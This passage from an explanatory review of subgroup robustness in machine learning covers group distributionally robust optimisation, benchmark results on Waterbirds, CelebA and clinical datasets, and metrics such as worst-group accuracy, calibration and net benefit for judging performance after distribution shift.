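where θ stands for the model's internal numbers and $L_g$ is the average loss on group *g*. By the argument above, this is the same as training for the worst possible mix. Earlier researchers had already proposed this objective. Sagawa and colleagues contributed a stable way of optimising it and showed what it takes to make it work for large networks. In its practical form, the algorithm runs as follows:

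1. Give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Take a batch of training examples and calculate each group's average loss.
3. Increase the weights of the groups with high losses, using the formula below.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

The reweighting update is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

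where η sets how quickly the weights move. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After one update, the weights are about 0.48 and 0.52. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would be about 0.31 and 0.69. In practice, the extra weight usually brings the second group's loss down, and the weights stop moving when the losses are equal.

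An older algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that it approaches the best solution when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but deep networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for the people or images the model is later used on.

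#### Why it needs regularization

A large network can memorise its training data. Once it has done so, every group's training loss is close to zero, and there is no longer a worst group for the algorithm to work on. The remedy is regularization, which means any restriction that stops the model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a penalty on large internal numbers, 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting for Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger for the CelebA portraits. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. This is how the worst group did on test images:

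| Regularization | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularization, group DRO made no difference on CelebA but helped on Waterbirds. Regularization without group DRO made performance much worse for the worst group. This makes sense because a model that can't fit all the data has to make errors somewhere. Ordinary training puts them in the smallest groups, where they raise average loss the least, while group DRO shifts them to other groups.

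Small groups still tend to do worse on new data than on training data. With group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group fell 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. This adjustment, which gives small groups extra priority, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. If $C$ is too large, the small groups do better at the expense of the large ones.

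A simpler alternative is to draw equally often from every group throughout training. After tuning, this reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.4% for group DRO, so most of the benefit there came from balancing. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, balancing reached 64.8% on the worst group, slightly less than ordinary training (66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Balancing uses fixed weights based on how common each group is, but a small group may be easy to learn and a larger one hard. Group DRO can respond to this because its weights depend on the losses.

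### What the benchmarks found

These are results on three datasets, from the people who developed the algorithm. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, carried out a much broader test, training over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguish four kinds of what they call subpopulation shift:

- spurious correlation, like the link between bird and background in Waterbirds
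- attribute imbalance, where some attribute, such as belonging to a particular demographic group, is rare in training
- class imbalance, where some right answers are rare in training
- attribute generalization, where the test data include attributes that never appear in training

All four are composition shifts if each group is defined by a combination of attributes and a right answer. In the last kind, the share of some groups rises from zero. The mixture argument still holds for such a group, but a developer with no examples of it can't measure the model's accuracy on it.

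The main results come from the hardest setting, in which no attribute information was available for training or for choosing between trained models. Group DRO then has to treat each class as a group, which makes it weaker than the version described above. The table shows worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the features from ordinary training and retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data.

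| Dataset | Kinds of shift | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
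| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| ImageNetBG (objects) | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms consistently help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, barely help with attribute imbalance, and do nothing for attribute generalization or make it worse. The table broadly fits this, but the gains also seem to depend on how poorly the worst group does under ordinary training. On MetaShift and MIMICNotes, the best method gained only three or four points over ordinary training. The gains of 20 points or more came on datasets where ordinary training had left the worst group below 70%.

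A separate experiment helps explain the pattern. Yang and colleagues rebalanced only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, but didn't change for attribute imbalance and fell by 0.4 for attribute generalization. In the first two cases, the network had apparently learned useful features but weighted them badly. In the other two, it probably hadn't learned the features it needed, and a new last layer can't add them.

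Across six datasets, choosing the trained model with the highest overall accuracy gave worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points lower than the best model available. Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy reduced that gap to 1.8 points, and doesn't require anyone to label the groups. Pretraining on a larger and more varied image collection also consistently raised worst-group accuracy, which fits the largest DINOv2 model's strong result on Waterbirds.

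#### A better worst group with more false alarms

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Worst-group accuracy can rise while precision falls when one of the groups consists of people with a rare condition.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 40 healthy patients. Its accuracy is 60% on the ill group and 96% on the healthy group, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 60%. A more sensitive model finds 85 ill patients but wrongly flags 135 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 85% on both groups, so worst-group accuracy is 25 points higher, but only 85 of its 220 alarms are correct, a precision of 39%. A training method that raises worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily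 produce a better model. That depends on how much harm a missed illness does compared with a false alarm.

#### Patient groups in hospital records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested such methods on patient groups defined by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. They used three databases of hospital records, the largest covering 212,140 patients, to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They compared ordinary training on all patients' data with training separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by their worst-group results, and several versions of group DRO.

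In the largest database, the ordinary model for predicting deaths in hospital had an AUC of 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 but only 0.73 for those aged 75 to 90. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) But the alternatives rarely did better than ordinary training, whether overall, for the worst group or for any particular group. In one exception, balanced sampling brought predicted risks for Black patients closer to the actual rates. When patients were grouped by age, group DRO made predictions worse for some groups, particularly younger patients.

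This differs from the Waterbirds results, possibly because the groups are defined differently. In Waterbirds, a model can learn a misleading shortcut in ordinary training, and reweighting discourages it from doing so. Groups based on age or sex alone don't separate the cases where a shortcut works from those where it fails, so reweighting them may correct little. If a model does badly for older patients because their outcomes are harder to predict from the records, giving those patients more weight won't supply the missing information. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data or reducing the noise in the prediction task instead.

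#### Changing the network's design

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) changes the network instead of the weighting of the groups, using the architecture search from Dooley's dissertation. This approach rests on the view that some of the bias comes from the network's design, which limits how much can be achieved by correcting the data, penalising unfairness in training or adjusting the outputs afterwards.

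On CelebA and VGGFace2, two standard collections of faces, the resulting models "Pareto-dominate" the other high-performing designs and existing methods of reducing bias. For each competitor, the search found a model at least as good on both accuracy and fairness, and better on at least one of them. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes narrow a performance gap without giving up accuracy. But the search doesn't train models against changed conditions, so it relates only indirectly to distribution shift. Yang and colleagues compared a few standard designs and found mixed worst-group results for images and little advantage over a basic model for text. A search over many designs may find improvements that such a comparison would miss.

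### Training for changes inside a group

Group DRO assumes that the training examples of each group represent that group well. This assumption is doubtful for a group with 56 images, and false if the group changes after training. Newer methods therefore train the model for a range of possible distributions around each group's training data.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, the 2025 paper that tested changes in species within Waterbirds groups, does this in the model's feature space, where images that the model treats as similar lie close together. During training, the method moves each example up to a limited distance in whatever direction makes the model's answer worse. The limit for group *g* is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so smaller groups have larger limits.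 On the original Waterbirds data, the limit is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Reweighting the existing examples alone couldn't do this, because the model would still train only on those examples.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea and adds a step to the group DRO algorithm. For each training example, the method searches for an altered version with a higher loss, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then calculates the group losses from the altered examples and updates the group weights and the model.

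They tested it on Adult, a dataset of 47,621 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Crossing three race categories with the two income levels gave six groups. In the training data, they made all levels of education equally common, while the test data kept the original distribution. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Average of group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy | Performance gap |
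| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| DRO without groups | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Group DRO | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| New method | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Training for shifts without using the groups gave the worst group an even lower result than ordinary training did. Group DRO produced nearly all the improvement over ordinary training, and the new method added about five points. That five-point advantage is much less certain than the gain over ordinary training, because results varied between runs by about six points for the new method and four for group DRO.

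The comparison also does not show how much of the problem came from the education shift. Ordinary training got almost everyone right in its best group and almost nobody right in its worst, which scored 0.08, a gap of 0.92. A model that predicts a low income for nearly everyone would produce this pattern, and the rarity of high earners could lead to such a model even without a shift. Testing a version with the same distribution of education in training and testing would have separated the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

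In a second test, which gives better evidence about the shift, Konti and colleagues varied the share of the test population with higher education from 90% to 10%. Across these mixes, the new method's worst-group accuracy stayed between 0.60 and 0.63, compared with around 0.40 to 0.45 for group DRO and less than 0.1 for ordinary training. They report each method at its best-performing setting, which may favor the methods that have a setting to tune. The education mix changes within the six race-and-income groups, so this is partly a within-group shift. It would have been a composition shift if the groups had also been defined by education.

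Even 0.63 is low for a question with two possible answers, and a minimum of 70% would rule out every method in the comparison. Konti and colleagues also note that the penalty has no physical meaning, so a developer can't easily tell whether a given setting prepares the model for a recession or for a move to another state.

#### Transfers between states

Kim and colleagues tested such moves with newer models, including TabPFN, which makes predictions by comparing a new case with labelled examples in its input. Their method adjusts how heavily the model weighs each example by updating only 8,320 of its parameters, or 0.016%. One version uses the group DRO objective, with groups estimated from the data. Another makes predictions from several subsets of the training data and trains the model to handle different mixtures of those predictions.

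On five standard tabular datasets, the group DRO version raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%. Updating the same parts of the model to minimise average loss gave only 47.3%, so the benefit came from the objective rather than the extra training. The method also raised average worst-group accuracy for four other recent models by 15 to 22 points, so this kind of training still helps strong general-purpose models.

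The results were more mixed for predicting income in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, where a move from one state to another probably changes both the mix of groups and the people inside them. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training state → test state | TabPFN | With group DRO | With several data subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
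| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Both versions improved the average over the three transfers but lowered worst-group accuracy in the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan. They also lowered it when training and testing were both in Massachusetts, from 77.0% to 70.9% and 72.8%. In these income tests, the method helped where the original model was weak and did harm where it was already fairly good. A developer would need to test the particular transfer, because an average improvement could hide a loss there.

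### Very small groups and the choice of training data

Most of the successes above come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, studied groups with far fewer. They built two variants of each of four image datasets, with 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. A ninth test used a real medical dataset of ovarian follicles with somewhat larger groups.

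They first trained a biased model in the ordinary way and then applied several correction methods to it. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 1 to 49 points in eight of the nine tests and lowered it in one. On one version of Camelyon17, where the task is to find cancer in tissue images from two hospitals with different colouring, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9%. On portraits where hair colour was correlated with gender, it rose by only one or two points. After correction, worst-group accuracy was above 70% in only one of the nine tests.

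The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images so that the model's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. In one test with simple coloured squares, it reached 88.3% accuracy for the worst group, compared with 50.3% for group DRO. But it had information that group DRO lacked, because its teacher was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. On the other version of Camelyon17, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

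When a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the developer can't reliably tell which version of the model is best. No training algorithm can fix this by itself. In a few tests, group DRO did better with estimated group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to this unreliability. Their results may be too pessimistic for current practice because they used small networks without pretraining, which tends to help small groups when done on large datasets, and applied group DRO only after ordinary training.

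Even when small groups need more data, it is often unnecessary to make every group the same size, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. They start with a simplified model in which each group's features follow a bell curve, and calculate how accurate the best linear classifier for each training mix would be on a balanced test set. Balanced training data gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the groups. The best tenth of the mixes all reached at least 91.8%, and many of them were far from balanced. They found the same pattern when they tested 343 training mixes on each of four image and text datasets, where some unbalanced mixes did better than the balanced one.

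The calculation also shows which change in the mix would raise average group accuracy fastest. Pan and colleagues compared making this change with moving straight towards a balanced mix, starting from three mixes for which the theory predicted a large difference. Their recommended direction gave the fastest improvement on all four datasets. This shows that the method can help, but the typical benefit is probably smaller because they chose the starting mixes for their large predicted difference.

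They also used the recommended mix as a target for resampling, which repeats or removes existing examples. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, repeating images until the groups were equal in size barely changed worst-group accuracy (37.6% before and 36.6% after), while repeating them to match the recommended mix raised it to 54.1%. Removing images gave 83.7% with balanced groups and 84.8% with the recommended mix. The balanced result must contain an error, however, because its reported average group accuracy, 77.7%, is lower than its worst-group accuracy.

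Developers with a fixed budget should estimate which examples would help most before paying to equalise the groups. The calculation depends on how easily the model can tell the relevant attributes apart, which developers have to estimate and may get wrong. It also maximises the average of the group accuracies. Worst-group accuracy rose too in these experiments, but Pan and colleagues leave open whether it would in general.

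## Which metric shows that performance is sustained

Pan and colleagues searched for the training mix with the best average over groups, while group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Someone testing whether a finished model's performance is sustained has to make a similar choice. They compare each group's scores before and after a change, and can reasonably summarise those scores in more than one way. Different summaries can rank the same models differently.

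### Five summaries of the same scores

Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of the population and a minority group the other 10%. Three models have these accuracies before and after a within-group shift:

| Model | Majority, before | Majority, after | Minority, before | Minority, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 94% | 85% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| C | 88% | 86% | 82% | 80% |

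In the notation of the wide definition, *M*(*g*, *q*) is the score of group *g* under condition *q*. Write $q_0$ for the condition before the shift, $q_1$ for the condition after it, and $\beta_g$ for each group's share of the population. The five candidate metrics then come out as follows:

| Metric | Formula | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average after the shift | $\sum_g \beta_g M(g,q_1)$ | 91.6% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
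| Worst-group accuracy after the shift | $\min_g M(g,q_1)$ | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| Performance gap after the shift | $\max_g M(g,q_1) - \min_g M(g,q_1)$ | 24 points | 1 point | 6 points |
| Largest drop within any group | $\max_g\,[M(g,q_0) - M(g,q_1)]$ | 15 points | 12 points | 2 points |
| Group and condition pairs at or above a floor of 80% | number of pairs with $M(g,q) \ge 80\%$ | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

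Model A has the best average because the average mostly reflects the majority group. The minority's loss of 15 points lowers it by only 1.5 points. With the same group accuracies, Model C would have a higher average than Model A if the minority made up more than 44% of the population.

After the shift, C is more accurate than B for both groups, so B's gap, though the smallest, benefits neither group and isn't a good reason to choose B. That gap narrowed from two points to one during the shift because the majority lost slightly more accuracy than the minority.

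C has the highest worst-group accuracy after the shift, but a developer couldn't have predicted this from worst-group accuracy before the shift, which was 88% for B, 85% for A and 82% for C.

C also has the smallest drop, but a drop, like output stability, measures only change. The share of pairs above the floor reflects the level of performance, but it depends heavily on where the floor is set. With a floor of 85%, A passes in three of the four cases and the others in two, so A looks best even though it scores 70% in the fourth. A tester can also raise the share by adding easy conditions.

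The wide definition requires every pair to reach the floor, which is the same as requiring the lowest score in the table to reach it. That score is 70% for A, 77% for B and 80% for C. It shows most directly whether performance stayed acceptable for everyone, while the drop and the gap are more useful for working out what went wrong. But among 1,000 people after the shift, C makes 10 fewer errors than A in the minority and 72 more in the majority, and the lowest score can't be used to judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

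### When accuracy is the wrong quantity

All five summaries work with any metric, and accuracy is often a poor one. For a model that detects a disease, sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. If a share π of a group is ill, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}.$$

Accuracy can therefore change even when only the rate of illness changes. For example, a pneumonia model might have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% for patients over 65. If 5% of them have pneumonia in summer, its accuracy is about 93%. If 20% have it in winter, accuracy falls to 88%, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Precision rises from 39% to 75%, meaning that more of the patients it flags are actually ill. High accuracy can also be misleading, because a model that never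 flags anyone is 98% accurate in a group where 2% are ill.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) treats accuracy as dependent on prevalence (how common the condition is) and also calculates sensitivity, specificity and AUC for each subgroup. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, combines the comparisons of sensitivity and specificity into one number, the equalized odds difference. This is the larger of the gap between groups in sensitivity and the gap in the rate of false alarms among healthy people.

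A minimum sensitivity isn't enough on its own, because a model can meet it by flagging everyone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assess 32 measures and object to rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Such a rule can require very different cut-offs for "high risk" depending on how common the disease is and how specific the model is. They argue that the cut-off should be based on the medical consequences of each kind of error.

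### Predicted risks and the decisions based on them

Many medical models output a probability, which a doctor or a rule then turns into a decision. AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave AUC unchanged, although a patient who almost certainly has cancer would then get a risk below 1%. AUC calculated separately for each group also can't show whether the model gives healthy men higher risks than ill women, because it only compares people within a group.

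Calibration measures whether the probabilities themselves are right. A model is calibrated for a group if, among members to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the condition. To calculate the expected calibration error, a tester sorts the group's members into bins by predicted risk and averages the difference between the predicted and actual rates:

$$\text{ECE}_g = \sum_m \frac{n_{g,m}}{n_g}\,\left|\bar y_{g,m} - \bar p_{g,m}\right|.$$

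Here $n_{g,m}$ is the number of people from group *g* in bin *m*, $\bar y_{g,m}$ is their actual rate and $\bar p_{g,m}$ is their average predicted risk. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 5% risk for 900 members of a group, but predicts 60% for the other 100, of whom only 30% are ill. The calibration error is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, which looks small. *KAISEN* therefore also reports the largest error in any bin, which is 0.30 here.

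Good calibration isn't enough. If 10% of a group are ill and the model gives every member a 10% risk, it is perfectly calibrated for that group but doesn't distinguish the members who are ill from those who aren't.

Net benefit puts the two kinds of error on one scale. If *n* is the number of people in the group, TP the number of ill people flagged, FP the number of healthy people flagged, and *t* the risk above which the model flags someone, then

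$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The fraction at the end is the weight given to each false alarm. At a cut-off of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one ill person.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. The model's AUC on the newer data was 0.91, but 434 of the women had malignant tumours, 23% more than it predicted. At a cut-off of 10% for advanced surgery, it flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, so its net benefit was 0.46 − 0.02 = 0.44. Giving everyone advanced surgery would have scored 0.43, and giving it to no one zero. The model was therefore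 only slightly better than giving everyone advanced surgery, which its AUC and its accuracy of 79% don't show.

They then recalibrated ADNEX to fit its probabilities to the newer patients. This improved the measures that are best when the probabilities are correct, but made accuracy markedly worse. The original risks had been too low, so recalibration probably pushed more women over the 10% line, which catches more cancers and causes more false alarms. A developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the recalibration, but accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, while the 10% cut-off treats a missed cancer as nine times worse.

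Net benefit also gives a way to decide cases like Yang and colleagues' trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision. In the earlier example, one model found 60 of 100 ill patients with 40 false alarms, and the other found 85 with 135 false alarms. If finding one ill patient is worth nine false alarms, the more sensitive model has the higher net benefit, 0.070 against 0.056. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed illness, the more sensitive model scores −0.050 and the other scores 0.020.

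Comparing net benefit directly between groups can mislead, because its maximum is the share of the group that is ill. In a group with 5% prevalence, a model can't score above 0.05, however good it is. It makes more sense to compare the model's net benefit, within each group and condition, with that of treating everyone and that of treating no one. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025) uses net benefit to analyse fairness, but this is still unusual. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 fairness metrics in 41 publications, and subgroup net benefit was the only one that measured clinical usefulness.

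All of these measures treat the recorded outcomes as the truth, so a claim of subgroup robustness is only as valid as those outcomes. Matos and colleagues describe a US model that underestimated Black patients' health needs because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, ignoring unequal access to care. The model could still have performed well for every group under every condition if testers had compared its predictions with actual costs.

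### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

Matos and colleagues also expect performance to vary naturally between subgroups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) develops this into the main objection to comparing groups at all. Even a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs usually performs unequally across groups, because their data differ. Yet researchers often take a difference in performance as evidence that a model is worse for one group, including in work that equates robustness with worst-group performance.

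Their benchmark is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which gives each person the true probability of the outcome given the inputs. For example, half the people in each of two groups might have a disease. The inputs separate people with a 95% risk from people with a 5% risk in the first group, but only people with a 60% risk from people with a 40% risk in the second. The Bayes-optimal predictor is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but it correctly classifies 95% of the first group and only 60% of the second. A larger dataset wouldn't narrow this gap, though more informative inputs might.

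Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to classify how groups can differ. They call these differences "shifts", but here the word refers to a contrast between two groups at one time. The examples in the table are only illustrations, and the last column applies to models that don't use group membership as an input.

| Case | How the groups differ | Example | What explains unequal performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
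| Covariate shift | Different inputs, but the same input carries the same risk | One group is older | Inputs |
| Outcome shift | Similar inputs, but the same input carries a different risk | An unmeasured pollutant affects one group | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |
| Label shift | Different outcome rates, but a given outcome looks the same | A disease is more common in one group | Outcomes |
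| Presentation shift | Equal outcome rates, but a given outcome looks different | A rash looks different on darker skin | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |

Covariate and outcome shift apply when the inputs influence the outcome, as age influences heart disease. Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Real groups may differ in both ways at once.

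Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance on every metric in any of these cases. It gives subgroups equal sensitivity and specificity only under label shift, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. A developer may then have to choose between equal error rates and better predictions. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, giving the model group membership generally improved its predictions, except under covariate shift or when the inputs already revealed the group. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, but net benefit improved along with the predicted probabilities.

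This is a strong objection to using the performance gap as a test. It has less force against a floor, because a floor doesn't require equality. The model in the imaginary example would pass a floor of 55% in both groups despite its 35-point gap. With a floor of 80% it would fail in one group, and retraining on the same inputs would not help. It would still be reasonable to say that the system doesn't work acceptably for that group, but wrong to conclude that the developers trained it badly.

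### Comparing similar people across groups

To find out what lies behind a difference, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. They choose a control variable *V*, which can be the inputs, the outcome or the model's score. They then weight each person by the estimated probability that someone with the same *V* belongs to the group, which makes the population resemble the group in that respect. Writing $M_g$ for the performance on the group and $\tilde M_g$ for the performance on the reweighted population, they calculate

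$$T_g = M_g - \tilde M_g.$$

Suppose a model is right about 90% of people under 65 and 75% of people over 65, and 40% of the population is over 65. Its overall accuracy is 84%. In one group, 80% are over 65, and reweighting the population to match that age mix gives an accuracy of 78%. If the model's actual accuracy on the group is also 78%, then *T* is zero and age accounts for the whole six-point shortfall. If the group's accuracy is 70%, age leaves eight points unexplained.

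The meaning of a zero depends on which variables are controlled for. For a model that doesn't use group membership, controlling for all the inputs tests whether membership adds information about the outcome. Controlling for the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Fairness researchers call this property sufficiency, and the best predictor always has it if it can use group membership.

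Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to census data from California, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, which 50.4% of white people and 20.0% of Hispanic people did. This difference alone can produce a large gap in accuracy. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be 80.0% accurate for Hispanic people and 49.6% accurate for white people.

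In the income task, the inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and knowing a person's group improved predictions only slightly. The second task was to predict who had public health insurance among people aged 65 or under who earned less than $30,000. Knowing the group improved these predictions for nearly every group, and controlling for the inputs generally didn't explain the differences in performance. When the model didn't know group membership, the same score also meant somewhat different risks in nearly all the groups. The results differed even though both tasks come from the same survey and state, so a developer can't assume that an explanation for one task will hold for another.

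#### How a control can hide a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues warn that these controls don't necessarily distinguish an unavoidable difference from a badly fitted model. For example, the model that is right about only 75% of people over 65 might do so badly because its training data included few older people. A group with many older members would then get worse results, but controlling for age would still give a *T* of zero, since the model performs equally badly for older people in every group. Age does account for the difference, but a better model might have removed much of it.

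The same problem affects controlling for scores. A model that gives everyone the same risk passes if the groups have equal outcome rates, even though it can't tell people apart. In the income task, scores were misleading for the small "Other" group. Adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may have caused a poor fit.

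Controlling for inputs can't reveal anything when the inputs almost identify the group, as some medical images may. The reweighted population then consists almost entirely of the group itself, so *T* is close to zero whatever the model does.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) splits subgroup differences in performance into systematic bias and variance. If predictions for a group are consistently too low, the developer can probably correct the cause. If they scatter widely around the right values, the group may be harder to predict, or there may be too little training data.

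Biased data collection makes interpretation harder still. If a dataset includes people partly because of their outcome, and the selection works differently in each group, even the best model for that dataset can give scores that correspond to different risks in different groups of the real population. Analysts can't detect this from the recorded data without some knowledge of how the selection worked. Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons alongside ordinary results for each group. Under the wide definition, the ordinary results matter more, because a controlled comparison may explain why a group fell below the floor but doesn't raise its score.

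### Splitting a drop into its causes

A similar reweighting can explain why performance fell over time or between places. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses it to separate the effect of changed inputs from the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

Some inputs may be common in the old data and rare or absent in the new, or the reverse. Cai and colleagues therefore build a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both. They train a classifier to predict which dataset each input came from, and give more weight to inputs whose source is hard to predict.

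Let $e_0(x)$ be the model's error rate on input *x* before the shift and $e_1(x)$ its error rate afterwards. Write $E_0$, $E_1$ and $E_S$ for averages over the old, new and shared inputs. The total rise in errors is then

$$E_1[e_1] - E_0[e_0] = \underbrace{E_S[e_0] - E_0[e_0]}_{\text{harder, familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[e_1 - e_0]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{E_1[e_1] - E_S[e_1]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

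For example, suppose a model moves from a hospital where 20% of patients are over 65 to one where 80% are. At the old hospital, its error rate is 5% for younger patients and 15% for older ones, or 7% overall. At the new one, it is 9% and 19%, or 17% overall. Averaged over a shared distribution with equal numbers of both groups, the old error rates give 10% and the new ones 14%. The ten-point rise therefore consists of three points from harder but familiar inputs (7% to 10%), four from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes (10% to 14%), and three from less familiar inputs (14% to 17%).

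Cai and colleagues show how this can guide a repair, using models that predict employment from census data:

- **Changed relation:** A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a changed relation, because Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
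- **Unfamiliar inputs:** A model trained only on people up to 25 was 66% accurate on the general population. Training on people of all ages raised this to 73%.
- **Harder, familiar inputs:** When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, this part of the drop was larger than in the previous case. Reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

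The cause was known in advance in these cases, which makes them a good check of the method but also easier than most real problems. The West Virginia case shows that the split depends on which inputs the developer records. The original model did not include education as an input, so a difference in education appeared as a changed relation between the inputs and employment.

Reducing one part of a performance drop can increase another. Cai and colleagues examined a method for classifying satellite images that trains the network to represent old and new images similarly. The method reduced the drop caused by changed inputs but increased the drop caused by a changed relation between inputs and labels, and it did no better on the new images than ordinary training.

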